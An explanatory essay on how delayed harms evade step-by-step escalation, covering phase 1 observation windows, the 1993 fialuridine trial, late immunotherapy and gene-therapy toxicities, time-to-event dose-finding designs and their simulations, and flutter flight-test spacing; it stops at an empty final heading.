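The volunteers in Rennes fell ill while they were still taking the drug. Other drugs cause harm weeks, months or years after investigators have judged a dose safe and moved on to the next. A longer observation window would catch some of this harm, but investigators have to set its length before they know how late the harm will appear.

### How investigators choose the window

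In most cancer trials the observation window is the first treatment cycle, usually three or four weeks. *A Phase 1 Dose-Escalation Study of PF-06671008*, which tested an antibody that directs immune cells to tumours, counted side effects for 21 days. A window this short suited older chemotherapy drugs, whose worst side effects tend to appear early. It suits many newer drugs less well, because patients keep taking them until the cancer becomes resistant or the side effects become intolerable. Investigators who expect late reactions sometimes choose a longer window. *Phase 1b study of intravenous coxsackievirus A21 (V937) and ipilimumab*, which combined a virus with an immunotherapy drug, planned to watch six patients for six weeks.

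Harm can appear after the observation window for several reasons, the simplest being that a drug builds up slowly. If the body takes four weeks to clear half of a drug, someone who takes it daily reaches only half of the eventual level after four weeks, and 88% after twelve. A drug may also stop cells from replacing components that run down slowly, such as the mitochondria that supply their energy, and the cells can then keep working for a while with those they still have. Some gene therapies can permanently change a cell's DNA, and an altered cell may take years to grow into a tumour.

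Immune reactions can come late because a drug may keep acting after most of it has left the blood. The cancer drug nivolumab blocks PD-1, a receptor that restrains the immune system's T cells. Its half-life in the blood is about 12 to 20 days, but *Primary lung cancer with delayed drug-induced interstitial lung disease after neoadjuvant chemoimmunotherapy* reports that it still occupies about 80% of the receptors up to 90 days after a single dose. It also cites a review of 23 patients whose immune side effects began at least three months after their last dose of immunotherapy, and in one case 28 months after. An observation window based on nivolumab's half-life would be much too short.

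### Fialuridine

In March 1993, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health began a trial of fialuridine, a new drug for hepatitis B. Fifteen patients were to take 0.10 or 0.25 mg per kilogram of body weight a day for 24 weeks, with an examination and blood tests every one or two weeks (McKenzie, Fried and colleagues, 1995, *Hepatic Failure and Lactic Acidosis Due to Fialuridine (FIAU)*).

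The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) reports that side effects were fairly mild for the first eight weeks, while the amount of virus in the patients' blood fell steeply. Nausea, vomiting and cramps then became more common. On 22 June the investigators discussed these symptoms with the sponsor, Eli Lilly, and decided to continue for another week because the drug seemed to be working so well. Three days later a man in his 13th week went to hospital with liver failure and a dangerous build-up of lactic acid, 17 days after he had stopped taking the drug.

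The investigators ended the trial the next day, but this was too late for most of the others. Seven of the ten patients who had taken the drug for more than two months developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they had liver transplants. One of the five had no new complaints and his liver was still working well when doctors examined him on the day the trial ended, but he died 20 days later.

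### Why earlier trials had not revealed the danger

In earlier trials, some patients took fialuridine at 1 mg per kilogram a day for 14 days, and others took up to 0.5 mg per kilogram a day for 28 days. The fatal trial used lower daily doses, which was a step down by the usual measure, but it extended treatment from 4 weeks to 24, a step ratio of 6 in duration.

The total dose does not fully explain the harm. One man took 1,353 mg in the 28-day trial and had only mild nausea and an episode of muscle cramps, although he died after a second course the next year. A woman who died had taken only 666 mg over both trials. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that time on the drug mattered as well as the amount.

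This fits the likely mechanism. Fialuridine becomes part of mitochondrial DNA, and McKenzie and colleagues think widespread mitochondrial damage probably caused the illness. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug completely stops cells from replacing their mitochondria, and that half of those remaining wear out every four weeks. If the liver fails when fewer than 15% are left, it fails in the 11th week. A four-week trial would not reveal the danger at any dose, because a larger dose cannot stop replacement any further. Testers may therefore need to raise duration in steps, just as they do with dose.

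Accumulation in the blood is a weaker explanation for the three-month delay. Early tests gave a half-life of 1 to 4 hours, but a more sensitive test, ready only in June 1993, gave 28 to 30 hours. With three doses a day, the drug would build up to almost six times the level from a single dose at the longer half-life, compared with at most 1.3 times at the shorter one. But the level would stop rising after about a week, so accumulation doesn't explain most of the delay.

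#### The death in the 28-day trial

*The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* is not quite right in saying that nobody had identified any toxicity in four earlier trials. In one of them, a 28-day trial with 24 patients and six months of follow-up, a man died four months after finishing treatment. He had lactic acidosis, an inflamed pancreas and fat in his liver, much like the later victims. Another man developed numbness and tingling five months after his last dose.

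The investigators had therefore found the harm during follow-up, but they could not tell what had caused it. The man who died had recently had his gallbladder removed, and the man with numbness had had similar symptoms years before. The number of deaths did not show whether the drug was responsible either. The Institute of Medicine assumed that 2 to 4% of such patients die each year, which gives a 21 to 38% chance that at least one of the 24 would die within six months even if the drug were harmless.

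A task force at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later recommended assuming that the drug caused every harmful event in a trial. The Institute of Medicine strongly disagreed. It found no negligence and concluded that nothing known at the time should have averted the disaster. It has a good point about the assumption, because investigators who blamed the drug for every harmful event would abandon many useful drugs for very sick patients.

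But the investigators could have acted on suspicion alone. They had told patients that the earlier death might be due to fialuridine, yet they enrolled ten people within 30 days. The Institute of Medicine itself calls this a "bolus" of patients, admitted without the usual delay to watch for toxicity. Most of them already knew the investigators from the 28-day trial and could start at once.

Spacing would probably have helped a lot. Five patients who did not start until June had taken the drug for less than a month when the trial ended, and they stayed well. If three patients had started first and the rest had waited about three months, about two people on average would have suffered severe liver damage instead of seven, and there would have been a 97% chance of at least one of the first three falling ill and providing a warning. Even a gap of two weeks between successive patients would have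 helped. If the first patient had fallen ill in the 13th week, only about three people would have taken the drug for more than two months by then, instead of ten. A gap of a day or two, which is common in first-in-human trials, would have made no difference, because the first ten patients already started about three days apart on average.

### Harm after the first cycle in cancer trials

Late harm is also common in trials of targeted cancer drugs, which act on particular molecules that a tumour depends on. *Phase I trials of molecularly targeted agents* (2011) reviewed the records of 445 patients in 36 trials at two hospitals, one in London and one near Paris. Postel-Vinay, who worked on the study, reported in *Redefining Dose-Limiting Toxicity* (2015) that more than half of the severe side effects came after the first cycle.

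Postel-Vinay, Collette and Paoletti (2014), in *Towards new methods for the determination of dose limiting toxicities*, found much the same in a larger study of 2,084 patients in 54 trials. Patients had 936 severe side effects in the first cycle and 1,087 in the next five. The first cycle had more than four times as many as the average later cycle, partly because patients left the trials and fewer remained at risk, but it accounted for only 46% of the total. Almost one patient in five had a first severe side effect after the observation window would normally have closed.

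Ignoring later cycles can change the result of a trial. Suppose a dose causes a dose-limiting toxicity in 20% of patients during the first cycle and in another 16% later. The total of 36% is above the usual limit of 33%. Investigators who follow the 3+3 rule and count only the first cycle will escalate beyond this dose 71% of the time. If they could count the later toxicities too, they would escalate 38% of the time.

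#### Immunotherapy

Late reactions are a particular concern with immunotherapy, though estimates of how late they appear vary. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* cites a pooled analysis of 576 melanoma patients on nivolumab, in which median time to onset ranged from 5 weeks for skin reactions to 15 weeks for kidney problems. By contrast, *Immune-related adverse events with PD-1/PD-L1 inhibitors*, based on 2,523 patients, reports that 57% of liver reactions and 45% of hormonal ones appeared in the first course of treatment.

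The most direct evidence on observation windows is *Delayed immune-related adverse events in assessment for dose-limiting toxicity* (Kanjanapan, Day and colleagues, 2019), which reviewed 352 enrolments in 21 early immunotherapy trials at a Canadian cancer centre. Only two side effects met the trials' definitions of a dose-limiting toxicity. Another 24, in 20 patients, would have qualified if they had happened inside the window.

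Kanjanapan and colleagues nevertheless support the usual window, because the risk of a first clinically significant side effect (for example, one that required steroids or made doctors stop treatment) was highest in the first four weeks. This is a good reason to watch patients closely at the start, but a short window may still miss most of the harm. Among patients on a single immunotherapy drug, the median time to a first clinically significant side effect was 146 days.

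A better argument for keeping the usual window in these trials is that the late toxicities affected only 5.7% of enrolments, so counting them would probably not have pushed many doses over a 33% limit. The exception would be a trial where they clustered at one dose, and an average over 21 trials cannot show whether that happened.

### Gene therapies

With gene therapies, which doctors usually cannot remove, the time between treatment and harm ranged from hours to years in cases that came to light in 2025 and 2026:

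| Treatment | Harm | Time after dosing |
|---|---|---|
| CAP-002, for a rare brain disorder | One child died after her brain swelled | Symptoms within 24 hours, death at about 65 hours |
| Elevidys, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Two boys died of liver failure | In hospital within two months, deaths within 90 days |
| A related treatment for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy | One man died of liver failure | In hospital within two months, death at 80 days |
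| RGX-121, for Hunter syndrome | Scans showed masses on the spines of five patients | About three to six years |

Sarepta makes both muscular dystrophy treatments. Elevidys was already on sale, and BioNews' *Patient dies after receiving gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy* reports that more than 800 people had received it before the first death. An earlier analysis of 156 patients had found eight cases of liver abnormalities, all of which resolved. If the true risk of death was one in 800, a group of that size had an 18% chance of including at least one death. Longer follow-up of the same 156 people would not have changed this, because the danger was rare as well as delayed.

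In July 2025, after the third death, the FDA (2025) put several of Sarepta's trials on hold and asked the company to suspend distribution of Elevidys. In November the FDA (2025) added its strongest warning to the label and withdrew approval for patients who cannot walk, the group that included both boys who died. It told patients to stay near a suitable hospital for at least two months after the infusion, and required Sarepta to follow 200 patients for at least a year. The new label also calls for weekly liver tests for three months, according to epocrates' *FDA adds boxed warning to Elevidys, limits use to ambulatory DMD patients* (2025). These periods match the known cases well, but an injury that took longer to appear would be missed.

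RGX-121 shows how slow an injury can be. Alvarado (2026), in *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*, reports that the FDA stopped testing for the second time that year after the scans. The company, Regenxbio, describes the masses as likely benign, and none of the five patients had symptoms. The masses may have begun to grow long before anyone scanned for them, so the true onset lag could be much shorter than three years. (Novartis has also received nine reports of tumours after its gene therapy Zolgensma, which is on sale, according to McKenzie (2026), in *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma*, but the link is only a possibility.)

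### Longer windows

Waiting longer before raising the dose would catch some delayed harms but not all. A 12-week window would have covered the hospital admissions after Elevidys but closed just before the first liver failure from fialuridine. No practical window would have covered the masses after RGX-121.

Longer windows also lengthen the trial. With six dose levels, extending the window from 4 weeks to 12 adds 48 weeks, and many patients with advanced cancer would leave before their window closed. Postel-Vinay describes an international survey of 65 investigators in which four out of five favoured a longer window, provided that it did not delay enrolment. Under the 3+3 rule this condition is almost impossible to meet, because nobody can start on the next dose until the window closes. Some statistical designs avoid this delay by using data from patients who are still in their observation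 window.

### Follow-up and cumulative review

Investigators can instead keep the short window and review the earlier cohorts again before each increase, as the European Medicines Agency already expects. Postel-Vinay and her colleagues recommend this for cancer trials, with each decision still waiting only for the current cohort's first cycle. *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* suggests a weaker version for trials that cannot extend the window, in which investigators consider all the immune side effects after escalation ends. This can improve the dose for the next trial but comes too late to protect patients in the current one.

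Cumulative review adds little time, but it gives investigators the most follow-up on the lowest doses, where harm is least likely. Suppose a new cohort starts every six weeks. When investigators choose the fourth dose, in week 18, they have up to 18 weeks of data on the first dose, 12 on the second and 6 on the third. If harm takes ten weeks to appear, they may see it at the first two doses but not at the third. Cumulative review therefore works best when the dose-response curve is shallow enough for some harm to appear at low doses.

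Detecting delayed harm also depends on people recognising it. Before the fatal fialuridine trial began, the investigators knew of eight deaths among patients from earlier trials of fialuridine or a closely related drug. Three were from liver failure and one was from pancreatitis. Each death had a plausible explanation, such as AIDS or another medicine, and even after the fatal trial the Institute of Medicine thought that only one was clearly due to fialuridine. It still recommended that sponsors report serious events cumulatively, including those they consider unrelated to the drug. This is sensible because a pattern may be visible across several deaths even if each seems explicable alone.

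The Institute of Medicine also wanted protocols to justify the length of follow-up, with a minimum of six months for drugs suspected of altering DNA. But it thought six months of follow-up would probably not have led anyone to cancel the fatal trial, since the 28-day trial had already had that much.

### Early signs

An earlier sign of harm shortens the onset lag, but investigators have to know which test will show it. Doctors usually look for liver damage by measuring ALT, an enzyme that leaks from injured liver cells. But ALT can also rise when hepatitis B treatment is working, because the immune system is destroying infected cells. The fialuridine investigators therefore set no ALT level at which they would lower the dose.

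A strict ALT limit would not have helped much. In the seven patients with severe liver damage, ALT rose on average to less than twice its level before treatment, and in one man who died it fell by more than half. Bilirubin, which causes jaundice, rose more than tenfold on average, but it was still normal in several of these patients when they stopped taking the drug. Biopsies might have given an earlier warning. Those taken after the trial ended showed the characteristic fat droplets in the livers of three patients with only mild toxicity, even though ALT had fallen or stayed low in all three. But a liver biopsy carries its own risks, and nobody knew in advance to look for fat.

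Enzyme tests are more promising for Elevidys. FDA reviewers noted that both boys who died had markedly raised liver enzymes, so weekly tests have a good chance of catching similar cases early. It is less certain that doctors can then prevent liver failure.

Better laboratory models could reveal delayed harm before the first human dose. Fialuridine had seemed safe in ordinary animals, possibly because human mitochondria take up the drug and mouse mitochondria do not. Peltz and Glenn report in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* that mice with partly human livers develop liver failure on the drug. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which harm to look for and roughly how long it would take to appear.

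Investigators can also miss harm by looking too late. Huxiu's *又一例女童基因治疗致死案被披露* (2026), a Chinese account of a medical journal's case report, describes the animal tests behind the gene therapy CAP-002. Monkeys received about twice the dose later given to a girl, and researchers who examined them months afterwards found nothing wrong. After the girl died, researchers repeated the experiment with a higher dose and different preventive medicines, and examined the monkeys' brains three days after dosing. They found local swelling, and one monkey died. Because the dose and medicines had changed too, the earlier examination may not fully explain the different result. But an injury that kills some animals within days may heal in the survivors, and an examination months later would then miss it.

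## Escalating before follow-up is complete

A longer observation window catches more late harm, but new patients keep arriving while it is open. Suppose the window is three months and one patient arrives each month, starting in month 0. The third patient's window closes in month 5, and by then two more patients have arrived and need a dose. If two patients arrive each month, five arrive during the wait.

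When new patients arrive before follow-up is complete, investigators can ask them to wait, turn them away, or choose their dose from incomplete results. Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Statistical Frameworks for Time-to-Event Dose-Finding Designs*, point out that the trial may be a patient's last treatment option and that the disease may be getting worse quickly. Waiting also typically costs several thousand dollars a day.

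Incomplete results can lead investigators to overestimate or underestimate a dose's toxicity. Suppose 20 patients start the same dose together, and six of them (30%) will have a dose-limiting toxicity within the window, three in the first half and three in the second. Halfway through, only the three patients who have already had a toxicity have a final result. Investigators who ignore the other 17 will estimate a toxicity rate of 100%, while those who count them as safe will estimate 15%.

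### The continual reassessment method

The best-known way of using incomplete results builds on the continual reassessment method, the model-based design that O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed in 1990. Investigators first guess the risk of toxicity at each dose, then let the results raise or lower all the guesses together. Liu, Yin and Yuan (2013), in *Bayesian Data Augmentation Dose Finding with Continual Reassessment Method and Delayed Toxicity*, use a common version with one unknown, *b*:

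estimated risk at a dose = (initial guess)^*b*.

If the guesses are right, *b* is 1. If toxicities are more common than expected, *b* falls and every estimate rises. Suppose the guesses for six doses are 8, 12, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, and the target is 30%. At first, the fourth dose matches the target. If early toxicities lower *b* to 0.5, the estimate for the fourth dose rises to 55%, and the first dose, now at 28%, is closest to the target.

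The standard method needs a final result from every patient before each update of *b*.

### Counting patients in fractions

In 2000, Cheung and Chappell introduced a time-to-event version, the TITE-CRM, which gives each patient without a toxicity a weight:

*w* = time followed / length of the window.

A patient who has finished the window has a weight of 1. If the risk over the whole window is *p*, and a toxicity is equally likely at any time within it, the chance that a patient has had no toxicity so far is 1 − *wp*. The likelihood, which measures how well a set of risks fits the results, is then

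*L* = (product of *p* over patients with a toxicity) × (product of 1 − *wp* over patients without one),

where *p* is the risk at the dose each patient received. For the 20 patients halfway through their window, *L* = *p*³(1 − *p*/2)¹⁷. This is highest when *p* is 30%, the true rate.

Lin and Yuan (2018), in *Time-to-Event Model-Assisted Designs to Accelerate Phase I Clinical Trials*, replace 1 − *wp* with (1 − *p*)^*w*, which is nearly the same when the risk is 40% or less. A patient with a weight of 0.5 and no toxicity so far then counts as half a patient who completed follow-up without one. If investigators have followed three patients for 90, 45 and 15 days of a 90-day window, and none has had a toxicity, the three count as 1 + 0.5 + 0.17 = 1.67 patients. If the true risk is 30%, there is a 57% chance that all three would have been well so far, compared with 34% if all three had completed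 follow-up. This is therefore fairly weak evidence that the dose is safe.

(Lin and Yuan also criticise the TITE-CRM for giving only partial weight to a patient who has already had a toxicity. This makes no difference to the estimates, because the weight then multiplies *L* by the same amount whatever the risk is.)

The weights are right only if the assumed timing of toxicities is right. If investigators expect a sixth of toxicities in the first month, a third in the second and half in the third, the same three patients count as 1.42 patients. If every toxicity comes in the last month, they count as one, because only the first patient has been through that month. Investigators can estimate the timing during the trial, but Lin and Yuan found that this hardly helped, since a small trial has too few toxicities to learn from.

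Fialuridine shows how weighting each week of follow-up equally could badly understate the risk of delayed toxicity. With a 24-week window, ten patients who had each taken the drug for eight weeks would have counted as 3.3 patients without a toxicity, but the first liver failure in the fatal trial came in the 13th week.

### Simpler rules

Many investigators prefer rules that need no model. In the rolling six design, which Skolnik and colleagues proposed in 2008 to speed up children's trials, up to six patients can start on the current dose while earlier results are pending. Investigators raise the dose if none of three to six patients, or at most one of six, has a toxicity. They lower it if two or more do. The design does not account for how long each pending patient has been in follow-up, so two days without a toxicity count the same as 21.

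Time-to-event interval designs use this information but keep the rules fairly simple. For TITE-BOIN, the time-to-event version of the Bayesian optimal interval design, Zhou and Ji explain that each missing result is replaced by the chance that the patient will still have a toxicity:

*p*(1 − *w*) / (1 − *wp*).

If *p* is 30%, this is 18% for the patient followed for 45 days and 26% for the one followed for 15. The three patients in the example then have 0.44 expected toxicities between them, a rate of 15%. With a target of 30%, the usual boundary for raising the dose is about 24%, so investigators who relied on this rule alone would raise the dose when only one patient had completed follow-up.

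Lin and Yuan propose a similar design, the TITE-keyboard, which counts a patient still in follow-up as a fraction of a patient. Investigators can work out every decision in advance and look it up in a table during the trial. Suppose one of three patients has a toxicity, and the other two have completed a third and a sixth of the window. Those two together count as half a patient without a toxicity, so the investigators lower the dose. If both had finished the window without a toxicity, the investigators would have repeated the dose.

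### Time saved in simulations

Lin and Yuan simulated trials with a three-month window, two new patients a month, and 36 patients in cohorts of three. Half of the toxicities came in the second half of the window. The table gives their results for one of six sets of risks, in which the third of six doses was closest to the 30% target:

| Design | Trials that chose the right dose | Trials that treated most patients above it | Average duration |
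|---|---|---|---|
| Continual reassessment method, full follow-up | 63% | 19% | 50 months |
| TITE-CRM | 62% | 18% | 27 months |
| TITE-keyboard | 56% | 8% | 27 months |
| Rolling six | 26% | 0% | 38 months |

Across all six sets of risks, the time-to-event designs saved about 22 months on average. In this example, the TITE-CRM saved almost two years with hardly any loss of accuracy and no extra overdosing. Rolling six looks much worse partly because it is more cautious. It most often chose the second dose, which had a 15% risk, and investigators cannot set a target rate for it.

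Barnett, Boix and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dose Finding Studies for Therapies with Late-Onset Toxicities* that statisticians tend to test their own designs in conditions that suit those designs. They compared eight designs in simulated trials of up to 30 patients, with a follow-up window of three six-week cycles and a new cohort at the start of each cycle. With a full set of stopping rules, the average duration over four main scenarios was 45 weeks for the TITE-CRM, 38 for TITE-BOIN and 57 for the TITE-keyboard. The keyboard design probably took longer because of its rules about when to wait.

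No design was the most accurate in every scenario. Barnett and colleagues preferred two overall. One is a model that estimates the risk in each cycle separately, and the other is their own version of the TITE-CRM, which uses the actual doses and two unknown parameters instead of one. When the lowest dose was the right one, their TITE-CRM chose it in 87% of trials with few stopping rules, but with the full set of rules it wrongly stopped half of the trials as unsafe. When every dose was too toxic, it stopped 73% of trials for safety, while the cycle-by-cycle model stopped 29% and its trials treated an average of 14 patients.

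Steep increases in risk caused a different problem. In one scenario, the first-cycle risk jumped from 5% at the third dose to 80% at the fourth. Even without the full stopping rules, the interval designs correctly chose the third dose in 83 to 93% of trials. But most of the eight designs treated about as many patients at the fourth dose as at the third. A trial can therefore identify the right dose after harming many of its patients. Adding the stopping rules greatly reduced the number treated at the fourth dose.

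This comparison provides little evidence about toxicity that comes late in the window. At the target risk, 77% of the toxicities occurred in the first of the three cycles. The TITE-CRM gave a patient who had finished one cycle a weight of only a third, so it erred toward caution.

Two of the eight designs also used data on milder side effects, which could in principle give an earlier warning. One of them had the shortest trials, at 29 weeks on average, but it often stopped too soon and chose too low a dose. *Evaluating Early-Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* reports that over 80% of the articles it reviewed treat toxicity as a yes or no, which ignores milder side effects.

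### Fast enrolment and late toxicity

The TITE-CRM is least safe when patients arrive quickly and toxicities come late. Liu and colleagues simulated this with six patients a month, a three-month window, and 70% of toxicities in the second half. In one scenario, the third of six doses was the maximum tolerated dose:

| | Full follow-up | TITE-CRM |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated above the maximum tolerated dose, out of 36 | 9.0 | 15.5 |
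| Trials that chose the right dose | 62% | 56% |
| Average duration | 36 months | 9 months |

The number of patients at each dose implies that the TITE-CRM would cause about 12.5 toxicities per trial, compared with 10.3 under full follow-up. Escalating early harms patients more than it harms the final choice of dose, because investigators make that choice after every patient has completed the follow-up window.

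Escalation can overshoot the safe dose because a new cohort starts about every two weeks, and the dose can rise one level each time. Patients can therefore start the sixth dose after two and a half months, before anyone has completed follow-up. If a toxicity takes two months to appear, investigators can raise the dose four more levels before they see it.

Better weights would not fully solve this. The version Liu and colleagues tested already adjusted its weights to the toxicities seen during the trial, yet it treated 13 patients above the maximum tolerated dose even when toxicities were equally likely at any time. Slower enrolment helped more, and at half the rate, the designs they compared performed about equally well.

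Liu and colleagues propose a design that repeatedly fills in the missing results by simulation. It treated 10.4 patients above the maximum tolerated dose, close to the 9.0 under full follow-up. However, it behaved oddly in their example of an oesophageal cancer trial. Nobody had a toxicity in the first 57 days, yet the estimated risk at the lowest dose rose from 17% on day 28 to 32% on day 57, and the design went back to that dose. They defend this as caution while many results were pending. But it conflicts with the principle of coherence described by Zhou and Ji, under which a design should not lower the dose over a period in which no toxicity has occurred. If investigators want more caution, a rule that makes them wait is easier to justify than a risk estimate that rises without any toxicity.

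### Waiting rules

Most time-to-event designs now include such rules. Lin and Yuan do not allow an increase until at least two patients have finished the window at the current dose. Zhou and Ji require at least one patient to have finished it without a toxicity. Under TITE-BOIN, investigators also stop enrolling when more than half of the patients at the current dose have results pending. In the example with patients at 90, 45 and 15 days, two of the three have results pending, so the investigators would have to wait.

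Zhou and Ji also describe a rule in which investigators calculate the chance that complete results would call for a lower dose than the one they are about to give, and wait if that chance is above a set limit. With the limit at zero, they never give a higher dose than they would have given with complete results.

Zhou and Ji tested these rules in simulations with a 28-day window and a new patient every ten days on average. The table shows how often each design gave a higher dose than it would have given with complete results, first with half of the toxicities in the second half of the window, and then with 80% in the last quarter:

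| Design | Average duration | Too high, evenly timed toxicity | Too high, late toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full follow-up | 594 days | 0% | 0% |
| TITE-BOIN, wait if more than half are pending | 435 days | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| TITE-CRM, same waiting rule | 438 days | 5.7% | 9.6% |
| Probability rule, limit of zero | 541 days | 0% | 0% |

The durations are for evenly timed toxicity. Late toxicity made mistakes much more common but increased overdosing only slightly. The share of patients treated above the maximum tolerated dose rose from 21% to 24% with TITE-BOIN and from 27% to 29% with the TITE-CRM. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly undemanding because only about three patients arrived during each window, compared with 18 in the simulations by Liu and colleagues.

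The zero limit keeps only a third of the time that TITE-BOIN saves. When investigators enrolled patients one at a time instead of in threes, the trial took 702 days, longer than it took with full follow-up in cohorts of three. The limit also does not protect against harm that appears after the window has closed.

### Real trials

Investigators do not always follow their waiting rules. Yin, Mander and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, re-examined a TITE-CRM trial that added cisplatin to another chemotherapy drug and radiation for pancreatic cancer. Two patients had to complete the nine-week follow-up window before the dose could rise. When the fifth patient arrived, only one had completed it, but the investigators raised the dose from 30 to 40 mg/m². Yin and colleagues suggest that the investigators may have accepted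 follow-up equivalent to two full patients. This is plausible because the first four patients had a combined follow-up weight of 1.97.

That increase did no obvious harm, since none of the five patients who received 40 mg/m² had a dose-limiting toxicity. At 50 mg/m², four of eight did. Liu and colleagues reproduce patient records that show how much the timing mattered. The investigators were worried about a possible toxicity in patient 15, so they gave patient 16 the lower dose. But they started patient 17 on 50 mg/m² on day 371. Patient 15 left the trial with a toxicity the next day, the third among the first seven patients at that dose, and patient 17 later had one too.

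The trial took 75 weeks and recommended 40 mg/m². Yin and colleagues estimate that full follow-up would have taken 162 weeks, but they get this figure by multiplying 18 patients by nine weeks, which assumes investigators treat one patient at a time. At the rate patients actually arrived, cohorts of three would have taken about 100 weeks. The TITE-CRM still saved time, but probably closer to six months than to the 20 months the estimate implies.

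Yin and colleagues found 141 trials published by March 2023 that used designs allowing dose decisions before follow-up was complete. All but three were in cancer. Of the 141, 76 used the rolling six design and 61 used versions of the TITE-CRM. The only TITE-BOIN trial they found had not yet published results. The TITE-CRM trials had a median follow-up window of 12 weeks. The longest window was 104 weeks, and a trial with a window that long would be almost impossible if each cohort had to complete follow-up before the next could start.

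More than half of the TITE-CRM trials used weights that assumed a toxicity was equally likely at any time in the window. Only five of the 61 trials reported all the details needed to reproduce the final analysis. Another 35 did not report when the toxicities occurred, so readers cannot tell whether the weights in those trials suited the drug.

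## Spacing flight test points

Flight test engineers rarely have to choose the next step from incomplete results. Flutter usually appears within seconds of an aircraft reaching a dangerous speed, so engineers can finish their measurements at one test point before the pilot flies to the next. But flutter leaves the pilot little time to react, so engineers must predict its onset speed from measurements at lower speeds.

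### Clearing one speed

An airframe has several natural patterns of vibration, called modes, each with its own frequency. A wing may bend up and down at 14 cycles a second, for example, and twist at 22. Before flight testing, engineers use a computer model to calculate how the modes will behave as speed rises, then shake the parked aircraft in a ground vibration test to check the model's frequencies. The frequencies matter because flutter often begins when the airflow brings two modes close together in frequency. The modes then exchange energy, and one gains damping while the other loses it.

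Testing and redesign on the ground can fail to remove a danger. AGARD's *Advanced Aeroservoelastic Testing and Data Analysis* (1995), the proceedings of a NATO meeting, describes an unmanned aircraft called HATT-X whose canard, a small wing near the nose, fluttered in a wind tunnel. Engineers built a stiffer, better-balanced canard for the flight tests, but it oscillated and broke.

The first test point is therefore well below the predicted flutter speed. At each point, the team goes through the same steps:

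1. The pilot holds the speed and altitude steady.
2. The pilot or a device on the aircraft sets the structure vibrating.
3. Sensors send the response to the control room by radio, and engineers estimate the frequency and damping of each mode.
4. The engineers compare these estimates with the model and with earlier points, and extrapolate to the next speed.
5. The test director tells the pilot to go on, repeat the point or stop.

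Engineers often express damping as a percentage, the damping ratio. After a disturbance, each swing is smaller than the one before by a factor of about

e^(−2π × damping ratio).

With 4% damping, each swing is about 22% smaller than the last. With 1% damping, it is only 6% smaller, and at zero the vibration no longer dies away.

A step in speed can mean a step in dynamic pressure, which measures the force of the oncoming air, or a step in Mach number. Flutter depends on both. At a fixed altitude, dynamic pressure rises with the square of the speed, so flying 5% faster raises it by about 10%. A pilot who climbs can raise the Mach number without raising the dynamic pressure, because the air gets thinner. Engineers often express dynamic pressure as equivalent airspeed, the speed that would produce it at sea level.

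### Early accidents and weak vibration

In the early years of aviation, pilots flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed to see whether it was stable. Kehoe (1995), in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, dates the first formal flutter test to 1935, when von Schlippe in Germany vibrated an aircraft at progressively higher speeds and plotted how far the structure moved. A weakly damped structure moves further under the same force, so a steep rise in movement indicated that flutter was near.

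The method worked on several German aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered during a test flight and crashed. Kehoe says the probable causes were inadequate equipment for shaking the aircraft and for measuring and recording its response. American testers used the method on a Cessna AT-8 in November 1941 and avoided destructive flutter "by the narrowest of margins".

Smaller steps help little if the vibration at each test point is too weak to reveal the dangerous mode, because every point then looks safe. In one test in the 1950s, the pilot's rudder pulses produced no flutter in a tail fin, but small rockets set it off at a speed 5 knots lower. The aircraft had therefore already flown faster than its flutter speed without anyone noticing. In 1986 a light aircraft, the Transavia PL12/T-400, passed flutter tests that relied on control pulses and natural turbulence. On a later flight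 in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently.

Weak vibration can also cause false alarms. It makes damping estimates scatter widely and tends to make them too low, so a team might slow down or stop unnecessarily. Engineers testing the B-58 bomber found they needed at least three to four times as much excitation as turbulence provided. Many later teams fitted small moving vanes to the wingtips or sent vibration commands to the control surfaces.

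### Extrapolating the damping

Suppose that engineers measure damping of 6% at 400 knots, 5% at 420 knots and 4% at 440 knots. Damping is falling by 0.05 percentage points per knot, so a straight line gives

predicted flutter speed = 440 + 4 / 0.05 = 520 knots.

This appears to leave 80 knots in hand. But damping often falls along a curve, and small errors in the readings can hide it. The table compares the straight line with two curves that pass within 0.2 percentage points of all three readings:

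| | 400 knots | 420 knots | 440 knots | Damping reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings, straight line | 6.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 520 knots |
| Curve bending down | 5.8% | 5.1% | 3.8% | 476 knots |
| Curve levelling off | 6.2% | 4.9% | 4.2% | never |

An error too small to notice can therefore remove more than half of the apparent margin, or make flutter seem impossible.

The next step has to be safe on the worst of these curves. If the damping curve bends down, a 20-knot step takes the aircraft to 460 knots with 1.9% damping, while a 40-knot step takes it past the flutter speed. The shorter step also shows which curve is right, because the straight line predicts 3% damping at 460 knots rather than 1.9%. A team that measured 1.9% would cut the following step to 5 knots or stop.

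Kehoe calls extrapolation to the next test point questionable for this reason, though it has worked when damping fell gradually. In tests of a KC-135 tanker fitted with winglets, two modes slowly coupled as speed rose, and the team stopped in time. For an F-16 carrying missiles, bombs and fuel tanks, a straight-line extrapolation came close to the speed at which damping reached zero. Engineers could check this safely because the vibration in that configuration stays limited. Kehoe doubts that these methods would give enough warning of a sudden drop in damping between two test points.

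He considers the acceleration from one point to the next the most critical part of the test. Engineers measure damping only once the speed is steady, so during the acceleration they watch the sensor traces and rely on experience. How far the aircraft overshoots the flutter speed depends on how fast it is accelerating. If it gains one knot per second, and the team needs five seconds to notice the vibration, call the pilot and stop the acceleration, the overshoot will be five knots. Accelerating more gently reduces the overshoot even if the distance between test points stays the same.

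### Lind's comparison of prediction methods

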